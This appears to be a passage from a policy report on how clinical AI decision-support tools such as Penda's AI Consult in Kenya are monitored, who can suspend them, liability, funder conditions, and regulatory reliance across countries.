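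These results are good, but finding no missed referrals among 146 severe cases is still compatible with a true miss rate of about 2%, by the rule of three. Brant and colleagues estimate that the program has referred at least 22,200 people with severe disease, so a 2% miss rate would mean that roughly 450 others went home without a referral. They also left out images on which the three specialists could not agree, and the program is probably most likely to be wrong on those.

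The sample included only about eight severe cases a quarter from Aravind, so it was less useful for noticing a rise in missed cases than its total size suggests. If the program had begun to miss one severe case in eight, a typical quarter would have included a single miss, which nobody would have taken for a trend. The published results also combine four and a half years of data, so the average could hide a few bad months. A quarterly sample of this size is much better for detecting a rise in false alarms, because nearly all of the patients are healthy.

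Software that performs well on average elsewhere may still perform poorly at a new site. When Duggal (2025) tested three eye-screening algorithms on Indian patients, sensitivity ranged from 60% to 80% and specificity from 14% to 96%. The algorithm with the lowest specificity would have sent most healthy people to a specialist.

Whether reviewers notice a change also depends on which errors they count. In two English hospital trusts, dermatologists checked every patient whom a skin-cancer program had cleared, as Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2023) report in *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*. In Birmingham, they found 11 cancers among the patients cleared by one version and none among those cleared by its successor. The new version also raised far fewer false alarms. A hospital that counted only cancers would have seen an improvement,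 but when precancerous and other suspicious growths are included, the share of lesions needing attention that the program referred fell from 93% to 87%.

### Another AI model as the reviewer

Few clinic networks can pay three specialists to read each record. Using a language model is cheaper. Korom and colleagues had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, rate visits. On history-taking, GPT-4.1 came within one point of a physician's score 87% of the time, while two physicians came that close to each other 78% of the time. Scoring within one point is a weak test of agreement, because a reviewer who gave every visit a 3 would pass whenever the physician's score was from 2 to 4. On whether the history contained any error, agreement corrected for chance (kappa) was 0.28 and 0.31 between the two models and the physicians, compared with 0.26 between physicians.

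The more serious problem appears when the scores are used to judge AI Consult. The table gives the reduction in errors among officers who had the tool, according to each kind of reviewer.

| Errors in | Physicians | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| History-taking | 31.8% | 46.5% | 46.4% |
| Tests | 10.3% | 9.9% | 13.7% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 19.4% | 16.4% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 21.5% | 19.1% |

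The gap is widest for history-taking, which fits the suspicion that officers had learned to write notes that suit a language model. Scoring more visits would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the exaggeration. All three models came from one company and may miss the same problems, so using a reviewer model from a different developer would be a sensible precaution.

A reviewing model can change too. If its developer updates it in the same month that AI Consult changes, nobody will know which change moved the scores. The network should keep the reviewer's version fixed where it can, and test it regularly on records that physicians have already scored. Korom and colleagues likewise suggest checking a model's ratings against physicians' ratings on a subset of cases.

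With those safeguards, AI scoring could help choose which records a physician should read. If scoring a note costs about as much as answering one of the Kenyan vignettes, Penda could score all of its 400,000 yearly visits for between $3,000 and $7,000. The physicians would still need to read a random sample, because otherwise they would never see the errors that the reviewing model misses.

### A control chart for a doubling of errors

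Suppose physicians re-read 100 randomly chosen records every week and normally find harmful advice in 4 of them. If they find 7 one week, the increase could easily be due to chance, and a network that investigated every such increase would have so many false alarms that it would soon stop investigating. A control chart plots the weekly counts and marks the limit at which to act.

The kind that suits a small, lasting change is a cumulative sum. Each week, the team takes the number of errors, subtracts a reference value of 5.8 and adds the result to the previous total. If the total falls below zero, it starts again from zero:

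new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this week's errors − 5.8)

The team investigates when the total passes a limit of 9. In this invented example, a new version arrives at the start of week 4 and raises the average number of errors from 4 to 8.

| Week | Errors in 100 records | Errors minus 5.8 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | −1.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 3 | −2.8 | 0 |
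| 4 (new version) | 7 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 9 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.2 | 4.6 |
| 7 | 10 | 4.2 | 8.8 |
| 8 | 8 | 2.2 | 11.0 (alarm) |

The reference value, 5.8, lies between the normal average of 4 errors a week and the average of 8 that the team wants to detect. A count of 5.8 would be about equally likely under either average, so higher counts are evidence that the rate has doubled and lower counts are evidence that it hasn't changed. At 8 errors a week, the running total of the excess over 5.8 grows by 2.2 a week on average. It takes a little over four weeks to reach 9, so the alarm typically comes with the fourth or fifth weekly count.

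The limit determines how often false alarms occur. Each error above the reference value makes a doubling of the average twice as likely relative to no change, so a total of 9 means a factor of 2⁹, or 512. By a standard statistical result, if the true average stays at 4, false alarms will be at least 512 weeks (nearly ten years) apart on average. The real interval is probably several times longer. A lower limit would catch a bad version sooner but waste more of the physicians' time.

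A simpler method would be to investigate any week with 12 or more errors. False alarms would also be rare, at about one in 1,500 weeks, but the team would need almost ten weeks on average to notice the doubling. Smaller changes are hard to catch with either method. The cumulative sum would take roughly four months to detect a rise from 4 to 6 errors a week.

Even with an alarm after five weeks, around 1,500 extra patients would already have received harmful advice, if the sample were typical of all Penda's visits, which number about 7,700 a week. That is a strong reason to run the fixed cases before a new version reaches any patient. The chart is for faults that the fixed cases did not cover.

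Reviewing 100 records a week would also take a physician 17 to 25 hours if each record took 10 to 15 minutes, which is how long the Kenyan doctors took to answer a vignette. A stricter reviewer can set off the alarm even if the software's performance hasn't changed.

The other checks can help to find the cause of an alarm, provided that some officers' alerts remain hidden.

| Likely cause | Fixed test cases | Red alerts that officers can see | Hidden red alerts |
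| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model, instructions or thresholds changed | Different results | Change | Change |
| The patients changed | Same results | Change | Change |
| Officers changed their habits | Same results | Change | No change |
| The reviewers became stricter | Same results | No change | No change |

Real cases will be messier, since an update often comes with new training and two causes may act at once.

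### When good advice looks wrong

Checking whether patients became ill after a warning can't replace the reviewers, because the warnings change what happens to the patients. Suppose AI Consult shows red for 100 children, 40 of whom would become seriously ill without treatment. The officers treat all 100, and only 10 become seriously ill. Comparing the alerts with the outcomes would suggest 90 false alarms, although the true number is 60. Penda might then make the tool warn less often and lose warnings like those that protected the other 30 children.

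Conversely, if officers stop acting on the alerts, more of the flagged children will fall ill, and the tool will look more accurate than before even if it has not changed.

Medical records have a similar flaw. When an officer changes a diagnosis from "cold" to "pneumonia" because of an alert, the record agrees with the tool whether or not the child has pneumonia. A reviewer should therefore see the note as it stood before the alert and judge the case without knowing what the tool recommended.

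In tuberculosis screening, the software's score often determines who gets the test that would show whether the score was right. People below the threshold may never give sputum, so programme staff don't find out which of them had the disease. Laboratory tests can also miss cases. Chen and colleagues describe a study of people living with tuberculosis patients, in which a single routine test found only 7 of 23 existing cases. More than 30% of those with a high X-ray score and a negative first test later turned out to have tuberculosis, so many apparent false alarms were correct.

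Chen and colleagues suggest testing everyone during validation, or at least a random sample of the people the software clears. In Manila, testing one in fifty of those below the threshold would add only one or two sputum tests on a busy day, but it would take many months to find even a few missed cases.

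## Who can act on a warning when the regulator cannot?

Suppose physicians reviewing Penda's records find that the newest version of AI Consult shows green for young children who are breathing too fast. Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board may have no power over the tool, or no staff free to investigate. Before the clinics open the next morning, Penda still has to decide what its officers should do.

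There are five main ways to act on a warning. The table shows who could carry out each one for AI Consult and who could order it. A regulator with a clear mandate over the software could order any of them.

| Action | Who has the technical means | Who has the authority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warn users | Penda, with a message in the electronic record; OpenAI, for other customers of the same model | Penda for its own staff; a health ministry or professional council for other clinicians |
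| Restrict a use, for example by hiding green ticks for children under five | Penda and its software supplier | Penda; an ethics committee while a study is running |
| Restore an earlier version | Penda for the instructions, thresholds and trigger rules; OpenAI for the model | Penda, provided that OpenAI still offers the old model |
| Switch the tool off | Penda; OpenAI, by ending access to the model | Penda; an ethics committee during a study; the ministry or county in public clinics |
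| Trace affected patients | Penda, from its logs and patients' telephone numbers | Penda; a court that can demand the records |

Penda appears in every row because it both develops and deploys AI Consult. A clinic that buys a finished product can warn its staff or stop using the product, but it will usually need the developer's help to restrict a particular use or restore an earlier version.

### Deployers, developers and model suppliers

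Penda has changed AI Consult quickly before. For example, it revised the instructions during the first month of the 2025 rollout. In an emergency, though, an engineer who knows how to switch the tool off may not feel entitled to, and the medical director, who has the authority, may not know how. A clinic network should have someone on duty with both the knowledge and the authority to switch it off.

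Switching AI Consult off also carries a risk, because clinicians may make more treatment errors without it. In Penda's 2025 comparison, the share of visits in which the panel of physicians found a treatment error was about eight percentage points lower with the tool. If that difference held for all of the network's roughly 7,700 weekly visits, a week without the tool would mean about 600 more visits with a treatment error, by the panel's broad definition. Hiding the green ticks for small children is probably better than switching everything off when a fault affects only that age group, but switching off is safer when nobody knows how far the fault extends.

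Tracing is the only one of the five actions that helps patients who have already gone home. Penda could search its logs for young children with a fast breathing rate and a green tick, then phone their parents. A call the next morning could get the feverish two-year-old to hospital a day earlier. But Penda could not reach most patients by phone during its rollout, so it would also need another way to find families.

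OpenAI couldn't trace the children because it receives the notes without names, but it may be the only organisation that can warn others. If the fault is in the model, tools that use it in other countries could have the same problem, and Penda does not know which clinics use those tools. OpenAI has a list of its customers, though it may not know which of them treat patients.

### Ethics committees in Tanzania

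A research ethics committee can suspend a study or withdraw its approval. During the AI Consult trial, the committees received reports of serious adverse events. Where the regulator has no mandate, an ethics committee may be the only outside body that has examined a tool.

Haule, Mloka and Aboud (2026), in *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight*, found that Tanzanian ethics committees are poorly equipped to follow up the AI studies they approve. Between October 2023 and June 2024, they interviewed people from 10 of the country's 17 registered committees: 15 committee members and 10 heads of secretariats, the offices that handle the committees' paperwork. Fewer than 10 of the 17 committees consistently work at full capacity.

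The head of one committee's secretariat called monitoring after approval "nearly impossible" with the staff and money available. Another committee's database was not designed for studies with so much data, and files sometimes went missing. Staff elsewhere could check that an applicant had filled in every form but could not judge whether an algorithm was biased. Only one of the 15 members was an information technologist, and the committees often relied on outside experts, who were not always available.

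Money was a problem even before approval. Committees rely partly on the fees researchers pay to submit proposals, and one member said some proposals waited two or three months for review because there were no funds. Submission fees also reward committees for reviewing new studies but not for monitoring approved ones. A separate follow-up fee, charged for as long as a study runs, might correct this.

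Haule and colleagues relied on interviews, so they cannot show how often the committees followed up a study or what the committees missed. The interviews also ended in mid-2024, when few of the committees are likely to have reviewed a tool like AI Consult. But the obstacles people described, such as missing staff and unsuitable databases, would persist without new money.

Even a well-funded committee loses its authority when the research ends and the tool goes into routine use. Before approving the study, it could reduce this gap by asking for a plan that names who will monitor the tool afterwards and who can switch it off.

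### Professional councils and health ministries

Kenya's Clinical Officers Council licenses the officers who use AI Consult and can discipline them, but it does not control the software. If it reprimanded one officer for trusting a green tick, other officers would still see the same tick. Punishment could also make officers less willing to report mistakes, as fear of blame did in Uganda's HIV clinics. A council would probably do more good by warning all its members about a known fault and telling them what they must check for themselves.

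A health ministry has more direct power where the state runs the clinics. It can refuse to buy a tool, or it can order staff to stop using it. In Kenya, though, county governments run most public clinics, so a national instruction would depend on officials in up to 47 counties to carry it out.

Ministries may also be reluctant to act against tools they have promoted. *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Rwanda's government wants decision support for its more than 60,000 community health workers. A minister who has publicly launched such a tool may find it embarrassing to withdraw it a few months later, which is a reason to agree in advance on the findings that would lead to a suspension.

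### What funders ask for

Funders can impose conditions that a weak regulator cannot, because a clinic or developer that wants the money has to accept them. Funders are spending large sums on AI. *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the foundation will spend at least $1 billion over two years on AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers. The Global Fund, which pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, has spent $170 million over four years on tuberculosis screening with AI, according to Cullinan.

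The Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced the Horizon 1000 programme in January 2026. They committed $50 million in funding, technology and technical support, and hope to reach 1,000 primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028. The programme starts in Rwanda and is due to extend to Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria. If it reaches its target, the commitment comes to about $50,000 per clinic, not all of it in cash.

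OpenAI's announcement, *Horizon 1000* (2026), includes a promise to learn "openly" and to judge success by what improves care, but it gives no terms for monitoring, reporting harm or stopping a tool's use. The partners may have put such terms in their agreements with governments and clinics, but a nurse or patient cannot learn from the announcement who would receive a report of harm. OpenAI also has a conflict of interest, because it is helping to fund a programme that might have to suspend a tool built on OpenAI's technology.

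A second programme, Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH), pays for evaluation. The Gates Foundation, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and Wellcome are putting $60 million into it, according to the Gates Foundation's *Philanthropic Partnership Backs Country-Led Research to Guide the Use of AI* (2026). Local researchers will help lead the evaluations, and the African Population and Health Research Center and another research organisation will coordinate the applications. The first round covers decision support in primary and community care, and all findings will be open access. Such evaluations are needed because only four of 86 randomised trials of AI health tools between 2018 and 2023 took place in low- and middle-income countries.

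EVAH gives outsiders a much larger role than Horizon 1000 appears to. But the Gates Foundation describes studies of whether tools work and are worth the money, and doesn't mention reporting of adverse events after the studies end. A tool could do well in an EVAH trial, and its developer could then change the model the following year with nobody monitoring it.

Funders have a reasonable argument for moving quickly. allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026) reports Gates's warning that introducing AI in Africa only after richer countries have benefited would deepen health inequality. If a tool prevents treatment errors, delaying it also harms patients. Gates expects faster progress in poorer countries because their governments are "making sure that it's moving at full speed". Peter Sands, the head of the Global Fund, thinks lighter regulation could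 help.

Lighter regulation also means that the funder's conditions may be the only binding rules. Requiring a clinic to keep its logs and report serious harm would hardly slow a rollout. A clinic needs to know whom to call and who may suspend the tool, so a statement of principles, such as the Gates Foundation's *Principles guiding our work with AI* (2026), cannot replace these conditions. Publishing the conditions would let staff and patients check whether anyone follows them.

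A funder's influence usually ends with the grant, and a funder that has publicly backed a tool may not be eager to hear that it does harm. Stopping payments can also hurt patients if the same grant pays for the clinic's record system.

### When a company monitors its own tool

Organisations with an interest in the result have done much of the monitoring so far. OpenAI and Penda themselves published the first large comparison of care with and without AI Consult. The results reached *Time* magazine and drew wide attention in global development, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*. A company that finds a serious fault in its own product may lose customers, funding or good publicity.

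The usual argument for having Penda do the monitoring is that nobody else can. Penda holds the notes, the advice and the version history, and its engineers understand how the parts of the system fit together. They found that acknowledging one red alert could set off another, which an outside physician reading finished records would probably have missed. Penda and OpenAI also published details of two deaths that they could have left out, so a conflict of interest doesn't always lead to concealment.

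But a clinic network that holds the logs need not be the only one to read them. Penda's own early audit found no unsafe advice, whereas the physicians in the record review by Agweyu and colleagues found a good deal. If the two groups defined harm differently, that is a good reason to have an outsider choose the definition. The record review was not wholly independent of Penda, but it shows that a clinic network can open its records to outside reviewers without closing a clinic or publishing a patient's name.

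A sensible division of work would leave the daily checks to Penda and give an outside group the right to draw its own random sample. That group should also see every report of serious harm and be free to publish its findings without approval from Penda or OpenAI. Otherwise the company could still decide which problems other people hear about.

### Terms for a contract

A contract can create some of these rights before a regulator has the power to do so. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* proposes that no one be allowed to deploy a tool without a document naming who is responsible at each stage. The document would cover development, integration with other software, local testing, routine monitoring, incident review, training and the authority to suspend use. It would also describe how one organisation hands a problem to the next.

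For a tool like AI Consult, four terms would matter most:

- **Notice of version changes.** The supplier would announce a change to the model several weeks ahead and keep the old version available meanwhile. Penda would need that time to run its fixed test cases, adjust its thresholds and, if necessary, go back.
- **Access to logs.** The clinic network would have the right to every input, output and version number, and could show them to a regulator or an independent reviewer. Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill would have made providers and deployers of high-risk systems keep such records for at least five years, according to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026), a legal guide.
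- **A duty to report.** The supplier would tell all its clinical customers about a serious fault within a fixed number of days, even if a customer in another country found it. The contract should also say that no confidentiality clause prevents staff from reporting harm to the authorities.
- **A right to suspend.** The clinic network could stop using the tool at once without paying a penalty. Officers must also be able to open the record and prescribe while the tool is off, or the right will be worthless in practice.

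Large suppliers may refuse these terms. Penda has 16 clinics, and OpenAI has little commercial reason to write special terms for a customer of that size. A ministry or funder buying for 1,000 clinics could bargain much harder, and the Gates Foundation could ask for all four terms in Horizon 1000. A network that can't get notice of changes could switch to an open-weight model.

Contracts are also weaker than law because normally only the parties can enforce them, and both may prefer to keep quiet about a fault. A contract therefore works best when someone outside the deal can also read the logs.

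### Chatbots on clinicians' own phones

None of this helps when an officer types a patient's symptoms into a general chatbot on a personal phone. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* calls this "workflow drift", in which a tool not certified as a medical device gradually comes to guide treatment without any hospital deciding to deploy it. Each clinician chooses privately to use the tool, and the clinic has no log, version number or count of the patients affected.

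The chatbot's developer has the most technical control. It can change how the model answers medical questions or add a warning, and it may store the conversation. But it probably doesn't know that the user is a clinician, and it can't find out what happened to the patient. The clinic knows who the patient is but doesn't know that the clinician asked a chatbot. If the advice is bad, nobody can trace the other patients who were treated based on it.

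A clinic could set a few rules for chatbot use, such as never entering a patient's name and always checking a dose in a national guideline, and ask about chatbot use in anonymous surveys. This would be more useful than a ban, which would be hard to enforce and might only lead officers to hide what they do. An officer who used a chatbot could also record it in the notes, if managers promised not to treat it as an offence.

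Another approach is to offer clinicians a better tool than the chatbots they already use. In Rwanda, a pilot gives clinicians free access by phone or computer to OpenEvidence, which answers questions from the medical literature and cites its sources. Participants evaluate the answers and flag those that fall short, according to Resolve to Save Lives' *45 Rwandan Clinicians Are Helping Shape Medical AI for Low-Resource Setting*. An official tool at least gives clinicians somewhere to send complaints. But they can flag only the mistakes they notice, and Penda's officers hardly ever gave a thumbs down. Clinicians may also keep using the chatbots they already like.

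Patients also use chatbots. Cullinan reports that Gates told the World Economic Forum that people in Africa should have a free AI "health advisor". If a mother asks a chatbot whether her child needs to go to a clinic and it tells her to wait, there may be no clinician involved and no medical record. Unless she kept the conversation, only the company would have evidence of the advice.

### Responsibility and redress in Kenya

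Suppose the two-year-old survives with lasting damage, and the mother learns that AI Consult showed green. According to Chambers, Kenya has no dedicated AI law in force, although several existing statutes cover parts of the problem. She could complain to the Clinical Officers Council or sue the clinic for negligence. The constitution also gives consumers a right to compensation for injury from defective goods or services, but it sets no test for whether a language model's advice was defective.

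Kenyan law draws on English common law, so British guidance gives some idea of the arguments Kenya's courts might hear. Health Education England lists negligence, product liability and vicarious liability, under which an employer answers for its staff. Responsibility could fall on the clinician, the organisation that deployed the tool, its developer, or those who approved it for clinical use. The mother's simplest claim would probably be against Penda, which employed the officer and built the tool. A claim against OpenAI would mean suing a foreign company and arguing over whether the model or Penda's instructions caused the mistake.

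She would still have to prove that the green tick made a difference. As with causality assessment, this depends on what the officer would have done without it, and Penda holds the best evidence of that. Kenya's Data Protection Act gives people a right to see personal data held about them, which might help her get the child's note. The Act also protects people from significant decisions made solely by automated processing, but this probably wouldn't apply because the officer made the final decision.

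Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill would have created a commissioner to monitor AI systems already on the market, investigate complaints, demand information, issue enforcement notices and impose fines, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026). Systems used in healthcare would have counted as high-risk. The commissioner could have delegated powers to an existing regulator, which might have settled the Pharmacy and Poisons Board's authority over tools like AI Consult. Deploying a high-risk system without a risk assessment could have led to a fine of up to five million shillings, two years in prison or both.

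A fine does not cover a child's hospital costs, however, and analysts quoted in Mwanaspoti's *Why gaps in AI Bill could expose Kenya to data exploitation risks* saw gaps in how the bill treats liability. The bill now looks unlikely to pass. In October a Senate committee rejected it over fears that harsh penalties and compliance rules would stifle local innovation (Ngugi, 2026, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*). In December a committee recommended that the Senate drop the bill and wait for a national policy (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*).

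### Responsibility and redress in Ghana

Ghana's position is similar. Its Public Health Act has no provisions on AI-assisted medical decisions, according to The Ghana Report's *The digital health vacuum*, so it does not divide responsibility between the clinician, the facility and the software company. Patients can still sue for negligence under the general law, but it is uncertain how a court would treat a clinician who followed plausible advice from AI.

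Agyei (2026, *Beyond the algorithm*), who works at a Ghanaian teaching hospital, calls this kind of gap an "accountability vacuum" but makes clear that some law applies. Agyei distinguishes legal liability from professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. The distinction is useful because a court might find the officer not negligent while the hospital still needs to change the tool. Agyei also proposes that hospitals plan in advance how to investigate incidents, inform patients and direct them to redress, though no law yet requires every part of that plan.

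Richer health systems have not settled these questions either. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of hospital AI with an emphasis on the United States, found that the duties of clinicians, hospitals and vendors were poorly specified. In one study it covers, it remained unclear who was responsible for 12 missed diagnoses of pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung).

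When liability is unclear, the clinician tends to bear the legal risk. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, a consultant psychiatrist expected to be held liable, as the clinician of record, for following bad AI advice, and said that Jordanian law did not settle whether the hospital or the software company would be liable. Clinicians who expect to be held liable may ignore good advice, or keep quiet about having followed bad advice.

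Clinic networks in either country could offer redress without waiting for a new law. They could promise to pay for further treatment whenever an independent reviewer finds that a tool probably contributed to harm. They could then seek to recover the money from the developer under the contract. The mother would not have to prove negligence. But reviewers will rate many missed diagnoses only "possible" or "indeterminate", so a promise limited to probable cases would exclude many of the families it was meant to help.

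## Can countries share or borrow oversight?

A regulator that can't assess or monitor AI tools by itself could use the work of one that can. Using another regulator's assessment in this way is called reliance, and poorer countries have depended on it for medicines for decades. It may not suit clinical AI as well, because a medicine works in much the same way in Lusaka as in London and an AI tool may not.

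### Reliance for medicines

The best-known source of borrowed assessments is WHO's prequalification programme. It began in 1987 to guide UNICEF's vaccine purchases and expanded to medicines in 2001 because of HIV, according to *A Road Map for Strengthening and Diversifying Regulatory Pathways in Africa* (Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo, 2026). WHO checks a product's safety, efficacy and quality. When the manufacturer later applies to a national regulator, the regulator can read WHO's assessment instead of repeating the work. The regulator still makes its own decision and remains legally responsible for it.

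Regulators also rely on each other. WHO keeps a list of authorities whose assessments others can trust, and all 39 are in high-income countries. In March 2025, WHO proposed a shortened prequalification review for products that these authorities have approved. It would rely more cautiously on regulators at maturity levels 3 and 4, which may be strong at some tasks and weak at others. Several southern African countries review applications together in a scheme called ZaZiBoNa. In its first ten years, the scheme assessed 333 applications and took a median of 12 months to reach a recommendation, while some national procedures took 650 days (about 21 months).

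The main arguments for reliance are that assessors are scarce and patients are waiting. A new medicine has historically taken four to seven years to register in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with six to twelve months in high-income countries. A similar delay would be worse for AI, because OpenAI might retire the model behind AI Consult before a four-year review was finished.

Countries have used reliance less than they could. By 2023, 59 countries had joined WHO's procedure for sharing its assessments of medicines and 49 the one for vaccines, but only a fraction had used either to register a product. Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo call the procedure more cumbersome than intended. WHO's prequalification team is also small. It did not prequalify the first mpox vaccine until September 2024, nearly two years after Europe and North America had begun using it.

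WHO has no equivalent programme for clinical AI. The roughly 1,143 products it had prequalified by December 2024 were medicines, vaccines, diagnostic tests, immunisation devices and products for controlling disease-carrying insects. A small regulator that wants to borrow an assessment of an AI tool will therefore usually have to borrow it from a rich country, often the United States.

### What an American clearance shows

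Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route. The manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, which usually doesn't require a new clinical trial. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. It found a registered trial for only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) and a published trial for 12. Three devices had a trial that mainly measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital.

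An African regulator would learn little about its own patients from these trials. Twenty-three of the 34 took place only in the United States, and 25 enrolled 500 people or fewer. Only nine reported results for any subgroup, such as women or older patients.

The figure of three is probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the trials through links in the FDA's summaries, which date from the time of clearance, so they could easily have missed a trial that began later. They also counted a trial only if a patient outcome was its primary endpoint. But even if the true number were ten times as high, about 98% of the devices would still lack such a trial. This matters less for software that measures the heart on a scan, which mainly needs to be accurate, than for a tool that recommends treatment, which should be shown to help patients.

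The review by Abulibdeh and colleagues shows that a clearance alone is weak evidence of benefit to patients. It can't show that regulators have been unusually lenient with AI, because it didn't compare AI devices with other medical devices, which often reach the market by the same route.

They propose that, after clearance, developers run a trial with at least 2,000 patients and patient-centred outcomes. That would be a large improvement for many hospital tools, but a trial of that size is too small for primary care. Even the AI Consult trial, with nearly five times as many patients, could not reliably have detected a doubling of hospitalisations and deaths.

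### Watson for Oncology abroad

Abulibdeh and colleagues argue in their review that FDA clearance often serves as a "de facto passport" for selling AI tools in other countries. This is plausible, since African regulators commonly accept certificates from richer countries for other devices. But the review's main example, IBM's Watson for Oncology, doesn't support the argument well.

Watson suggested treatments for cancer patients. According to the review, it was first cleared in the United States and then deployed in India, China and Denmark, where its agreement with experts was as low as 12% for stomach cancer in China and 33% in Denmark.

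The American clearance of Watson is doubtful. Fierce Healthcare reported that IBM pressed lawmakers to keep the FDA from regulating Watson as a medical device. In Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a South Korean researcher said that neither South Korean nor American regulators required a clinical trial before IBM sold the system to hospitals.

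Doctors at a Copenhagen hospital tried Watson on 31 test cases and fully agreed with its advice in about a third of them, so the Danish figure is roughly right. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 50%. "Deployed" is wrong, because the hospital decided after the test not to buy the system, Scientific American reports. This is an example of a local test that worked.

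The Chinese figure is the lowest of several. The review *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* reports that Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020) also compared Watson with doctors treating stomach cancer at a Chinese hospital and found 54.5% agreement. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* reports agreement of 71% to 82% for stomach cancer in Thailand and 93% for breast cancer in India.

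Agreement is also a poor measure of quality, because the doctors may be wrong. The reasons for disagreement are more informative. Doctors at a single New York hospital had trained Watson, and its advice reflected their preferences. In one Chinese comparison, the main reason for disagreement was cost. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a systematic review that covers 26 studies of Watson, found that agreement ranged from 23% to 96% and was generally lower where patients had limited access to the recommended treatments. Tian and colleagues expected agreement to be much higher if IBM added local treatments.

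Watson is good evidence that an AI tool's usefulness depends on local practice. But hospitals abroad seem to have bought it without any regulator's assessment, so it does little to show that American clearance helps a tool sell in other countries.

Abulibdeh and colleagues cite *Artificial intelligence for strengthening healthcare systems in low- and middle-income countries*, by Ciecierski-Holmes, Singh and colleagues (2022), as evidence of a broader pattern of unreliable tools in poorer countries. That review's search ended in September 2021, before clinics had tools like AI Consult.

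### Which parts of an assessment can be borrowed

Reliance doesn't have to be all or nothing. Some of a foreign regulator's findings would hold anywhere, and others would need a local check.

| Part of the assessment | Can a small regulator borrow it? | What it would still need to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software quality and data security | Mostly | Whether local clinics have the same version |
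| Accuracy | Partly | Accuracy and thresholds for local patients |
| Effect on clinicians and patients | Seldom | Whether staff act on the advice, and whether patients can get the recommended care |
| Recalls and safety notices | Yes | Whether anyone in the country uses the product |

Tuberculosis software shows why accuracy needs a local check. At the manufacturer's threshold, the software missed about a quarter of known cases in Manila. A regulator that borrowed a foreign approval along with that threshold would have had no warning of this.

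A basic check need not be expensive. Suppose a regulator runs X-rays from 100 people with confirmed tuberculosis through the software, and the software detects 90 of them. The true detection rate is then probably between 83% and 94%. A test of this size is imprecise, but it is enough to reject a threshold that misses a quarter of cases. The regulator would also need X-rays from healthy people to count false alarms. Neighbouring countries with similar patients could share the results, as the ZaZiBoNa countries share reviews of medicines.

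Such schemes would have to be selective. At ZaZiBoNa's pace of about 33 applications a year, reviewing all 1,357 American devices would take about 40 years. But most of those devices will never reach southern Africa, so a joint programme could start with the few that several countries already use.

Reliance also fails when no other regulator has approved the tool. Penda built AI Consult for its own clinics, and the tool had no foreign approval for Kenya's regulator to rely on.

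### The HealthAI Global Regulatory Network

HealthAI, a non-profit in Geneva, runs a network in which governments are supposed to share what they learn about AI in health. The British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), was the first to join, in June 2025. The MHRA said at the time that members would share early warnings on safety, monitor how tools perform in practice and shape international standards.

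By July 2026 the network had ten members: the United Kingdom, Singapore, India, Zambia, Vietnam, Brazil, Indonesia, Peru, the Philippines and Portugal. Zambia is the only African one. Kenya isn't a member, although HealthAI held its first global forum in Nairobi.

Rwanda was expected to join too. HealthAI's *Annual Report 2025* says that Rwanda, Peru and the Philippines finalised agreements in late 2025 and would join in early 2026. Peru and the Philippines signed in January, but Rwanda was not among the nine members that HealthAI (2026) named in March, and Portugal became the tenth in July. Rwanda may still join, but there is no public sign that it had joined by July. Its membership matters because the Horizon 1000 programme is starting there.

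A country joins HealthAI's network in stages, according to HealthAI's website. HealthAI first reviews whether the government is committed, whether its regulation is ready and whether it will contribute to the network. The two sides then sign an agreement that includes terms for sharing data. After that, HealthAI assesses the country's existing rules, holds a workshop, writes a plan and provides training. Countries with weak regulation can apply, but "regulatory readiness" is one of the criteria, so those that most need help may find it hardest to qualify.

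The early work has been modest. In November 2025, 15 people attended a two-day workshop in Lusaka. Registrants came mainly from the health ministry, the military medical service and two health organisations. An online course on responsible AI for sub-Saharan Africa drew 430 registrations, but 128 people attended the first session and between 50 and 90 attended the later ones.

Who signs the agreement also matters. The British and Portuguese regulators signed for their countries, and the official who signed for Singapore also heads its regulator. In the other seven countries, the partner is a health ministry or another public body, such as a research institute in India and a health information centre in Vietnam. These bodies may be the right ones to plan national policy, but if they receive a warning about a dangerous tool, they may have to find the agency that can suspend it, and some countries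 have no such agency.

### An early warning system still under construction

The network's promise most relevant to monitoring is its Global Early Warning System, through which members would report harm from AI and coordinate their responses. The system is not yet running, although HealthAI's website describes it in the present tense, as something members take part in. According to the annual report, HealthAI was building the infrastructure during 2026 and planned to begin testing in the first quarter of 2027. There is no public record of the system carrying an alert.

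Once HealthAI's alert system is running, it will depend on what members can detect. Few members are likely to have a working system for collecting reports about AI, so most early alerts will probably come from richer members and concern products used in their countries, as with VigiBase for medicines.

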